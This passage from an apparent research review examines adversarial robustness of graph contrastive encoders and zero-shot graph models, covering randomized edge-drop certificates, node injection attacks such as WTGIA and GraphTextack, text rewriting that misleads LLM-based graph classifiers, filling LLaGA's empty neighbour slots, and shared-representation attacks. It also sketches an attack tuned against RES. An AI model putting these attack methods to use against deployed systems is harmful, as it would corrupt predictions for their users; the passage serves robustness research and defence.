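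GRV can also miss attacks that matter to a linear probe. Suppose an attack swaps the embeddings of two classes. The mutual information between the graph and its embeddings would not fall, but a probe trained on the clean embeddings would get both classes wrong. Xu and colleagues derive theoretical links between GRV and the robustness of classifiers, but a low GRV alone doesn't ensure that a probe already in use is robust.

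This formulation represents the graph with fixed-size matrices, so it covers changes to edges and features but not node injection, which would add a row and a column for each new node. Extending it to injection would require a way to measure distance between graphs of different sizes.

### Voting over graphs with most edges removed

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) proposes RES (Randomized Edgedrop Smoothing). To classify a node, RES makes many copies of the graph, deletes each edge from each copy with probability $\beta$, runs the encoder and probe on every copy, and picks the class predicted most often. During training, RES also deletes edges this way from one of the two contrastive views, so that the encoder learns to handle sparse graphs.

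Suppose that $\beta=0.9$ and an attacker adds three edges near a node. All three vanish from a copy with probability $0.9^3=0.729$. A copy without them is one that RES could equally have drawn from the clean graph, so the attack can influence at most 27.1% of the votes on average. In Lin and colleagues' argument, it can take up to 0.271 of the vote from the leading class and give up to 0.271 to a rival. The prediction therefore can't change if the leading class was ahead by more than 0.542 on the clean graph. For $k$ added edges, the required lead is

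$$p_A-p_B>2\Delta,\qquad \Delta=1-\beta^k,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the leading class and its closest rival. A node with vote shares of 80% and 15% has a lead of 0.65, so its prediction is guaranteed against three added edges. Four would require a lead of 0.688.

Lin and colleagues' formula multiplies $\beta^k$ by a second factor that is never more than 1. If RES deletes edges independently, $\beta^k$ is the exact probability that all $k$ added edges are deleted, so the extra factor only makes the certificate more conservative. Even the simpler formula requires a larger lead than necessary. In the worst case for the node above, the leading class keeps its lead of 0.65 among the 72.9% of copies without added edges, and the other 27.1% are all assigned to the rival class. The leading class would still be ahead by $0.729\times0.65-0.271\approx0.20$. On this reasoning,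 a lead of 0.372 is enough for three edges.

A lead can't exceed 1, which limits the number of edges that any certificate of this kind can cover:

| Probability of deleting an edge | Genuine edges kept per copy | Most added edges covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 692 |

These limits assume a unanimous vote and exact vote shares. Lin and colleagues estimate the shares from 200 copies and require 99.9% confidence. On Cora, even 200 identical votes would establish a lead of only about 0.91, so the limit at $\beta=0.9$ falls to five edges.

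Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes for which RES guarantees a correct classification despite a given number of added edges. On ogbn-arxiv it was 43.96% for up to ten added edges, compared with 65.2% accuracy on the clean graph in the main experiments. By the formula above, the certified result requires $\beta$ above 0.933. Lin and colleagues report their other certified accuracies only as curves. At $\beta=0.999$ the curve is almost flat, because an encoder that receives one edge in a thousand hardly uses the graph. This guarantee has the same weakness as GNNGuard's robustness on Chameleon.

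RES still benefits from the graph at more moderate settings. When Lin and colleagues removed all the edges at test time, or from both views during training, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked graphs. Removing all the edges from just one training view worked about as well as RES, which suggests that the encoder learns to predict from a node's own features what its neighbourhood would have added.

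Earlier certificates for supervised GNNs use noise that can add edges as well as delete them. When Lin and colleagues applied this kind of noise to GRACE, its accuracy under Nettack was at most 27% on Cora and 42% on Pubmed, compared with 79.4% and 82.5% for RES. However, the lowest flip rate they tried was 10%, which would add about 366,000 false edges to Cora if applied to every pair of nodes. They cite an earlier method that adapts the noise to sparse graphs but don't include it in this comparison.

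The theory behind RES defines robustness without labels: an encoder is robust at a node if the node's attacked embedding stays closer to its matching sample than to any negative sample. In practice, the certificates are computed by counting the probe's predictions, so each one applies to an encoder and probe together. A developer who trains a new probe for another task has to compute the certificates again.

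### Extending the guarantee to injected nodes

Lin and colleagues mention new nodes in their threat model, but the theorem behind their formal guarantee covers only changes to edges. It represents a graph by which pairs of nodes share an edge, and it holds the features constant. An injected node brings new features, so the theorem as written doesn't apply to it.

The argument can be extended to injected nodes, however. If every edge between an injected node and the original graph is missing from a copy, no information from that node reaches the target, whatever its features are. The copy then gives the same prediction as one drawn from the clean graph. The number $k$ must include every injected edge that can affect the target. For a two-layer GCN, these are the injected edges attached to the target or any node within two hops of it. Edges attached two hops away count because they change node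 degrees, which changes the weights of other edges. Edges between injected nodes don't count.

This extension assumes that the attacker injects nodes after training and that the encoder uses only the target's neighbourhood. If the encoder normalised its vectors over the whole graph, for example, even an isolated fake node would change the target's vector.

The guarantee therefore depends on the number of injected edges near the target rather than the number of injected nodes. With $\beta=0.9$, it could cover six injected nodes with one nearby edge each, or one node with six. It could not cover a single node with twenty nearby edges, because all twenty are deleted only 12% of the time. At $\beta=0.99$ it could cover three such nodes, but each copy would keep only 1% of the genuine edges. The number of nearby injected edges also rises quickly on dense graphs, where many can fall within two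 hops of a target even if few attach to it directly.

Certificates made for injection, such as node-aware bi-smoothing, count injected nodes as well as added edges, and they use random deletion of whole nodes as well as edges. If each node except the target is deleted with probability 0.9, three injected nodes are all deleted with probability 0.729, however many edges they have. If only edges are deleted, at the same rate, three injected nodes with twenty nearby edges each are all cut off with a probability of about 0.002. Either procedure leaves the target with about a tenth of its genuine neighbours, so node deletion is much better suited to defending against attackers who give each fake node many edges. A developer could use it with a frozen encoder and probe, because smoothing requires only their predictions.

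### TDGIA and AGIA against a GRACE encoder

Lin and colleagues also tested a contrastive encoder directly against general injection attacks, using TDGIA and AGIA on GRACE. This test did not turn up in the search mentioned earlier. They trained the encoder on the clean graph, fitted a linear probe, then injected as many nodes as there were targets. RES used 50 copies and $\beta=0.9$. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

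| Dataset | GRACE, no attack | GRACE, TDGIA | GRACE, AGIA | RES, no attack | RES, TDGIA | RES, AGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Pubmed | 79.5 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Physics | 94.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 65.1 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

Without RES, TDGIA reduced accuracy by a relative 70.9% on Cora, 36.4% on Pubmed, 44.5% on the Physics co-author network and 38.1% on ogbn-arxiv. Injection can therefore badly damage a contrastive encoder. The experiment includes no supervised model, so it does not establish whether injection harms contrastive encoders more than supervised ones.

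The injection budget was also generous. If the targets were all the test nodes, the attacker added 1,000 nodes to Cora's 2,708, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed 60. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of edges per injected node. They conclude that injection is much more powerful than changing edges, since PR-BCD, an edge-changing attack, lowered GRACE's accuracy on Cora only from 77.1% to 75.8%. But PR-BCD could change only 10% of the edges, or about 540, and it seems unusually weak here. Guerranti and colleagues ran a version against GCA with half that budget, and it caused a relative drop of 22%. Their version was adapted to the model, whereas Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the encoder's architecture.

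RES protected GRACE almost completely on three of the four graphs without lowering its clean accuracy. For DGI and BGRL, clean accuracy either improved or stayed within 0.2 points of the original. The main drawback is that each prediction requires 50 runs of the encoder, or 200 for a certificate.

On ogbn-arxiv, RES recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Lin and colleagues don't explain this, but each target may have received more injected edges there. If the number matched the graph's average degree, a target would have about four on Cora, all missing from 66% of the copies, and about fourteen on ogbn-arxiv, all missing from 23%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Physics is at least as densely connected and barely lost any accuracy. Each Physics node has 8,415 features, compared with 128 on ogbn-arxiv, so the encoder may work better on Physics when most of the edges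 are gone.

Lin and colleagues do not describe an attack optimised against RES. An attacker who knew about the random deletion could optimise the injected features over many randomly thinned copies of the graph and concentrate edges on fewer targets. If one target has seven injected edges, at least one of them remains in 52% of the copies. Those copies also lose most of the target's real neighbours, so one fake neighbour can make up half of the average the encoder computes.

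## ZeroGAR and node injection against pretrained graph models

The contrastive encoders described so far needed a linear probe fitted to labelled nodes. Zero-shot graph models remove this step. A developer trains such a model once on a few source graphs, then applies it to a new graph with different classes, without labels or further training. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these models against injected nodes, changed edges and rewritten text.

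### How a model labels an unfamiliar graph

These models rely on text. Each node has some, such as a paper's abstract or a product description, and each class has a name or short description. Three of the models (G2P2, ZeroG and GraphCLIP) turn both into vectors in the same space and pick the class whose vector is most similar to the node's. If $h_i$ is the embedding of node $i$ and $t_c$ the vector of class $c$, the prediction is

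$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_c\ \frac{h_i^\top t_c}{\|h_i\|\,\|t_c\|}.$$

The length of $h_i$ doesn't affect which class is predicted, so this is a linear probe with weights $t_c/\|t_c\|$. The weights come from class descriptions instead of labelled nodes, but an injected node still has to overcome the same kind of margin. This probe may be easier to attack than an ordinary one because text encoders are often public. Anyone who knows the class descriptions could then compute the weights, and from them the most damaging direction, without any labels.

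Zhang and colleagues group these three models with OFA as GNN-based predictors. OFA also combines node text with neighbour aggregation, but it trains binary classifiers to predict whether a node belongs to each class.

Other models use a large language model (LLM) to make the prediction. Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Vicuna and G1 receive the graph as text. The prompt contains the target node's text, followed by the text of up to 20 direct neighbours and five nodes two hops away. GraphGPT, LLaGA, TEA-GLM, GOFA and UniGTE instead receive graph tokens, which are vectors that an encoder computes from the node texts and the structure around the target. These models usually receive the target's text as well.

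Only some of these models learned their graph representations without class labels. G2P2 and GraphCLIP both train contrastive encoders. G2P2 matches nodes with their texts and neighbourhoods, and GraphCLIP matches small subgraphs with summaries written by an LLM. TEA-GLM's GNN is probably contrastive too, since the settings for its first training stage include random edge removal and a temperature, as in GRACE. However, TEA-GLM then relies on an LLM for its predictions. OFA's classifiers need labelled source nodes, and ZeroG's fine-tuning most likely does too. Llama, Qwen and Vicuna had no training on graphs, and G1 learned from synthetic graph problems. The other token-based models train on prompts with correct answers, which can include class labels.

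### What the injection experiment found

The attack, WTGIA, must give its injected nodes readable text. It picks their edges with ATDGIA's method and optimises a list of words that each node's text should contain or avoid. An LLM then writes the text accordingly. WTGIA is an evasion attack computed on a GCN surrogate, and the same injected nodes are used against all 13 models. The surrogate presumably needs labels from the target graph, so the attacker uses information that the victim models are trained without.

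The nodes in the six target graphs represent papers (Cora and CiteSeer), books (History and Child), Instagram users and Wikipedia pages (WikiCS). The attacker had three budgets for each graph, which on Cora were 30, 60 and 120 injected nodes. On most of the graphs, the smallest budget was about 1% of the original number of nodes and the largest was between 4% and 6%, but on WikiCS they were 3% and 12%.

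For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also changed between one and 30 edges per target, depending on the graph and budget. In a separate attack, they had an LLM rewrite the text of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. The average relative accuracy drops were:

| Attack | GNN-based predictors | LLMs given text | LLMs given graph tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected nodes | 19.22% | 0.69% | 7.01% |
| Changed edges | 18.37% | 3.10% | 2.45% |
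| Rewritten text | 8.28% | 21.19% | 20.27% |

Weighting every graph and budget equally changes the injection averages slightly, to about 18%, 2% and 6%, but not their order.

Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. In the next table, clean accuracy is the average over the six graphs, and the last column is the share of originally correct predictions that became wrong.

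| Model | Clean accuracy | Relative drop under injection | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 22.7% | 13.25% | 23.8% |
| G2P2 | 35.2% | 9.06% | 21.5% |
| ZeroG | 41.6% | 41.59% | 48.3% |
| GraphCLIP | 57.2% | 12.97% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.0% | 3.74% gain | 21.3% |
| Qwen3 | 50.9% | 0.33% | 18.7% |
| Vicuna | 35.9% | 7.82% | 43.7% |
| G1 | 50.0% | 1.67% gain | 19.3% |
| GraphGPT | 27.9% | 33.24% | 49.9% |
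| LLaGA | 22.3% | 1.48% | 34.6% |
| TEA-GLM | 40.7% | 1.33% | 11.3% |
| GOFA | 44.4% | 7.34% | 10.8% |
| UniGTE | 32.5% | 8.32% gain | 11.2% |

ZeroG and GraphGPT account for much of the damage. Excluding ZeroG would lower the average drop for GNN-based predictors to 11.8%, and excluding GraphGPT would lower the average drop for models given graph tokens to only 0.5%.

G2P2 and GraphCLIP are the most relevant models because their encoders learned without labels and make the predictions themselves. They had the smallest drops among the four GNN-based predictors, so the benchmark provides no evidence that training without labels makes an encoder more vulnerable to injection. But the four differ in many other ways. For example, ZeroG combines features over ten rounds, so an injected node can affect nodes ten hops away. GraphCLIP trains on views with adversarial changes, which may help protect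 it, but the largest injection on History still lowered its accuracy from 56.85% to 36.16%.

### Does the node's own text protect it?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results arise because injection changes a target's neighbourhood but not its text. A GNN combines the target's text with information from its neighbours, while an LLM can rely on the target's text and largely ignore the neighbours. The other two attacks fit this explanation. Changing edges, which also leaves the target's text intact, mainly hurt the GNN-based predictors, while rewriting the text hurt the LLMs more. Vicuna, the weakest of the LLMs given text, lost the most under injection, perhaps because it makes less use of the target's text.

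The explanation doesn't account for the differences among the models given graph tokens, though. These models usually receive the target's text too, but their results range from a 33% drop for GraphGPT to an 8% gain for UniGTE.

The choice of surrogate may also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues optimised the injected nodes against a GCN, which should make them more effective against other models that aggregate neighbours. They did not optimise the injected text to mislead an LLM. On Child, where a node has about 30 neighbours on average, some injected neighbours might not appear in the prompt. The small drops therefore show that these LLMs resist an attack transferred from a GCN, but an attack adapted to them could do more damage.

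Accuracy can also stay level while many predictions change, because new correct answers offset new errors. On average, GNN-based predictors lost 28.1% of their correct predictions, LLMs given text lost 25.7% and LLMs given graph tokens lost 23.6%, so the three families look much more alike by this measure. Some of these losses are probably noise, because the LLMs given text choose their answers partly at random and would change some of them in a second run on the same graph. On Child, Llama lost about 30% of its correct answers whether the attacker injected 750 nodes or 3,000. Repeated runs without an attack would show how much of the loss is due to injection.

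The results for rewritten text also need care, because the prompt told the LLM to write something that did not belong to the original class, but the benchmark still counted the original label as correct. A model that classified the new text correctly would be marked wrong. On Cora, Llama's relative drops were 8.4%, 18.8% and 38.8% when 10%, 20% and 40% of the texts were new, about what one would expect if it classified the new texts correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried TextFooler, which replaces words while trying to preserve the meaning. It lowered the accuracy of the LLMs given text by an average of only 2.4%, although this attack was also computed on a different model.

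### Defences without labels from the new graph

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences, but only against changed edges, so the results don't show how much accuracy either would recover after node injection. One defence replaced a model's GNN with GNNGuard. The other removed edges between nodes with dissimilar features, the kind of pruning that HAO evades. On Cora and CiteSeer, with five edge changes per target, neither defence improved accuracy consistently, and GNNGuard substantially lowered the clean accuracy of GNN-based predictors. Zhang and colleagues say a likely reason is that a fixed similarity rule doesn't suit every new graph.

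### GraphTextack's search for text and edges

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) queries the victim, as QUGIA does, instead of using a surrogate, and chooses the text and edges of injected nodes together. It is a poisoning attack on OFA and on a GCN whose input features come from a language model. Both victims learn from labels.

GraphTextack adds one node at a time through an evolutionary search:

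1. It creates a set of random candidates, each with a list of edges and a class. The number of edges follows the degrees of existing nodes.
2. It draws the candidate's features from those of existing nodes in the chosen class. In practice, an attacker could do this by copying an existing text.
3. It queries the victim and scores each candidate.
4. It keeps the best candidates, combines their edges and classes, and makes random changes. After several rounds, it adds the winner to the graph.

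The score for an injected node $w$ is

$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_2(w)|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal N_2(w)}|C_v-C'_v|+\beta\,\mathrm{PR}(w),$$

where $\mathcal N_2(w)$ is the set of nodes within two hops, and $C_v$ and $C'_v$ are the victim's highest class probability for $v$ before and after the injection. $\mathrm{PR}(w)$ is the node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

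The first term is an imperfect measure of harm. If a node's probabilities for two classes change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the prediction flips but the highest probability stays the same. The term also rewards making a correct prediction more confident. Even so, removing it weakened the attack much more than removing PageRank did. On WikiCS with 5% injected nodes, OFA's accuracy was 61.35% under the full attack, 66.83% without the first term and 61.97% without PageRank.

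The next table gives OFA's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | GraphTextack, 1% of nodes | GraphTextack, 5% of nodes | WTGIA, 5% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95 | 73.99 | 62.02 | 65.80 |
| Pubmed | 71.65 | 60.78 | 42.05 | 43.10 |
| WikiCS | 76.31 | 71.69 | 61.35 | 60.95 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.44 | 71.95 | 66.61 | 67.61 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | 83.51 | 78.99 | 69.05 | 71.83 |

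With 5% injected nodes, GraphTextack caused relative drops of 12% to 41%. It was the strongest of the attacks tested on every dataset except WikiCS, but it often beat the runner-up by less than one point.

The zero-shot benchmark also tests WTGIA on OFA. On Cora, WTGIA caused a relative drop of 18.7% in this experiment but only 3.8% in the benchmark, with a similar number of injected nodes. However, the zero-shot OFA had a clean accuracy of only 26.01%, so its accuracy had much less room to fall. The attack in the benchmark also came after training instead of before it, so the comparison doesn't show that zero-shot use makes OFA more robust.

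### Filling empty slots in LLaGA's input

LLaGA, which uses graph tokens, has a weakness that ordinary GNNs don't share. It describes a node's surroundings with a fixed number of slots, such as ten for the direct neighbours, and fills any empty slots with placeholders. The average Cora paper has about four neighbours, so about six of its ten slots hold placeholders. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) replace these placeholders with unrelated nodes.

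They tried three versions of the attack. The first fills the slots with nodes more than two hops away. The others use one distant node with many edges, or several such nodes. LLaGA's accuracy, as a fraction, was:

| Dataset | No attack | Distant nodes, evasion | One well-connected node, evasion | Several, evasion | Several, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
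| CiteSeer | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Pubmed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Olatunji and colleagues call this node injection, but the added nodes appear to be existing ones that the attacker connects with new edges, which would make it a graph modification attack. An attacker could presumably fill the slots with fabricated nodes too. The results concern how LLaGA prepares its input and the projector that passes this input to the LLM, so they provide little evidence about encoders trained without labels.

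Poisoning did much less harm than evasion. In poisoning, the developer retrains the projector on the altered graph, which seems to let the projector adjust to the injected nodes. Olatunji and colleagues attribute Pubmed's resilience to its size, but size alone is a weak explanation. LLaGA describes each node only by its surroundings, and the average Pubmed paper has only about 4.5 neighbours, so it has nearly as many empty slots as a Cora paper.

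The experiment also shows why LLaGA's drop of 1.48% in the zero-shot benchmark is not good evidence of robustness. Its clean accuracy on Cora in that benchmark was 14.76%, about what random guessing among seven classes would give.

### One change that affects several graphs

Pretrained graph models convert different graphs into a shared representation, so a single change might cause errors on all of those graphs. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, test this on six models, including OFA and ZeroG. Their main attacks change features, edges, class descriptions or the representations themselves after training, and do not inject nodes.

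Editing a class description is the simplest case. The model compares every node with the same class vector $t_c$, so changing a few words affects all the scores for that class. With at most eight edits per description, the attack reduced the accuracy of OFA and ZeroG on citation graphs by 32% to 69% in relative terms. It had no effect on ZeroG on two social networks. The attack changes the probe but not the node embeddings, and it requires access to descriptions that the developer would normally control.

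Kumar and Mishra also looked for a single vector that, when added to the embeddings, would cause errors on several citation graphs. They computed it on Cora and applied it unchanged to Pubmed, which has different classes. An unrestricted vector caused a relative drop of 76% on Cora but only 6% on Pubmed, no better than a random vector. Restricting it to 16 directions that the graphs share reduced the drop on Cora to 51% but raised it on Pubmed to 22%. One vector can therefore harm more than one classification task, but the harm doesn't always transfer, and in other tests vectors computed on Cora had little effect on a Reddit graph. An attacker who can only edit inputs may be unable to shift the embeddings this way.

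Sharing a representation did not by itself make most models more fragile. Ordinary GNNs failed when a directed shift reached 48% to 70% of the embedding's length, and two of the pretrained models failed in the same range. OpenGraph, however, failed at 12%.

OpenGraph is also a special case for injection because it builds its node representations from a singular value decomposition of the whole adjacency matrix. A fabricated node can therefore, in principle, change the representation of every other node, not only those within a few hops. In a supplementary test, Kumar and Mishra found that injecting more nodes disturbed this kind of representation more.

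Backdoor attacks on pretrained graph models work differently, because they plant a trigger during training or fine-tuning and aim to leave general accuracy intact.

None of the defences Kumar and Mishra tried worked against an attacker who knew about them, but detection was more successful. They recorded the range of representations on clean data and flagged any that fell far outside it, which requires no class labels. The test separated attacked inputs from clean ones almost perfectly for two models, but it worked poorly on ZeroG's text embeddings, which vary in many more directions. An attacker could partly evade detection, but against one model doing so reduced the relative accuracy drop from 37% to 12%. A developer could apply the same test to a frozen encoder after new nodes join the graph, though the test would need to distinguish ordinary new nodes from fabricated ones.
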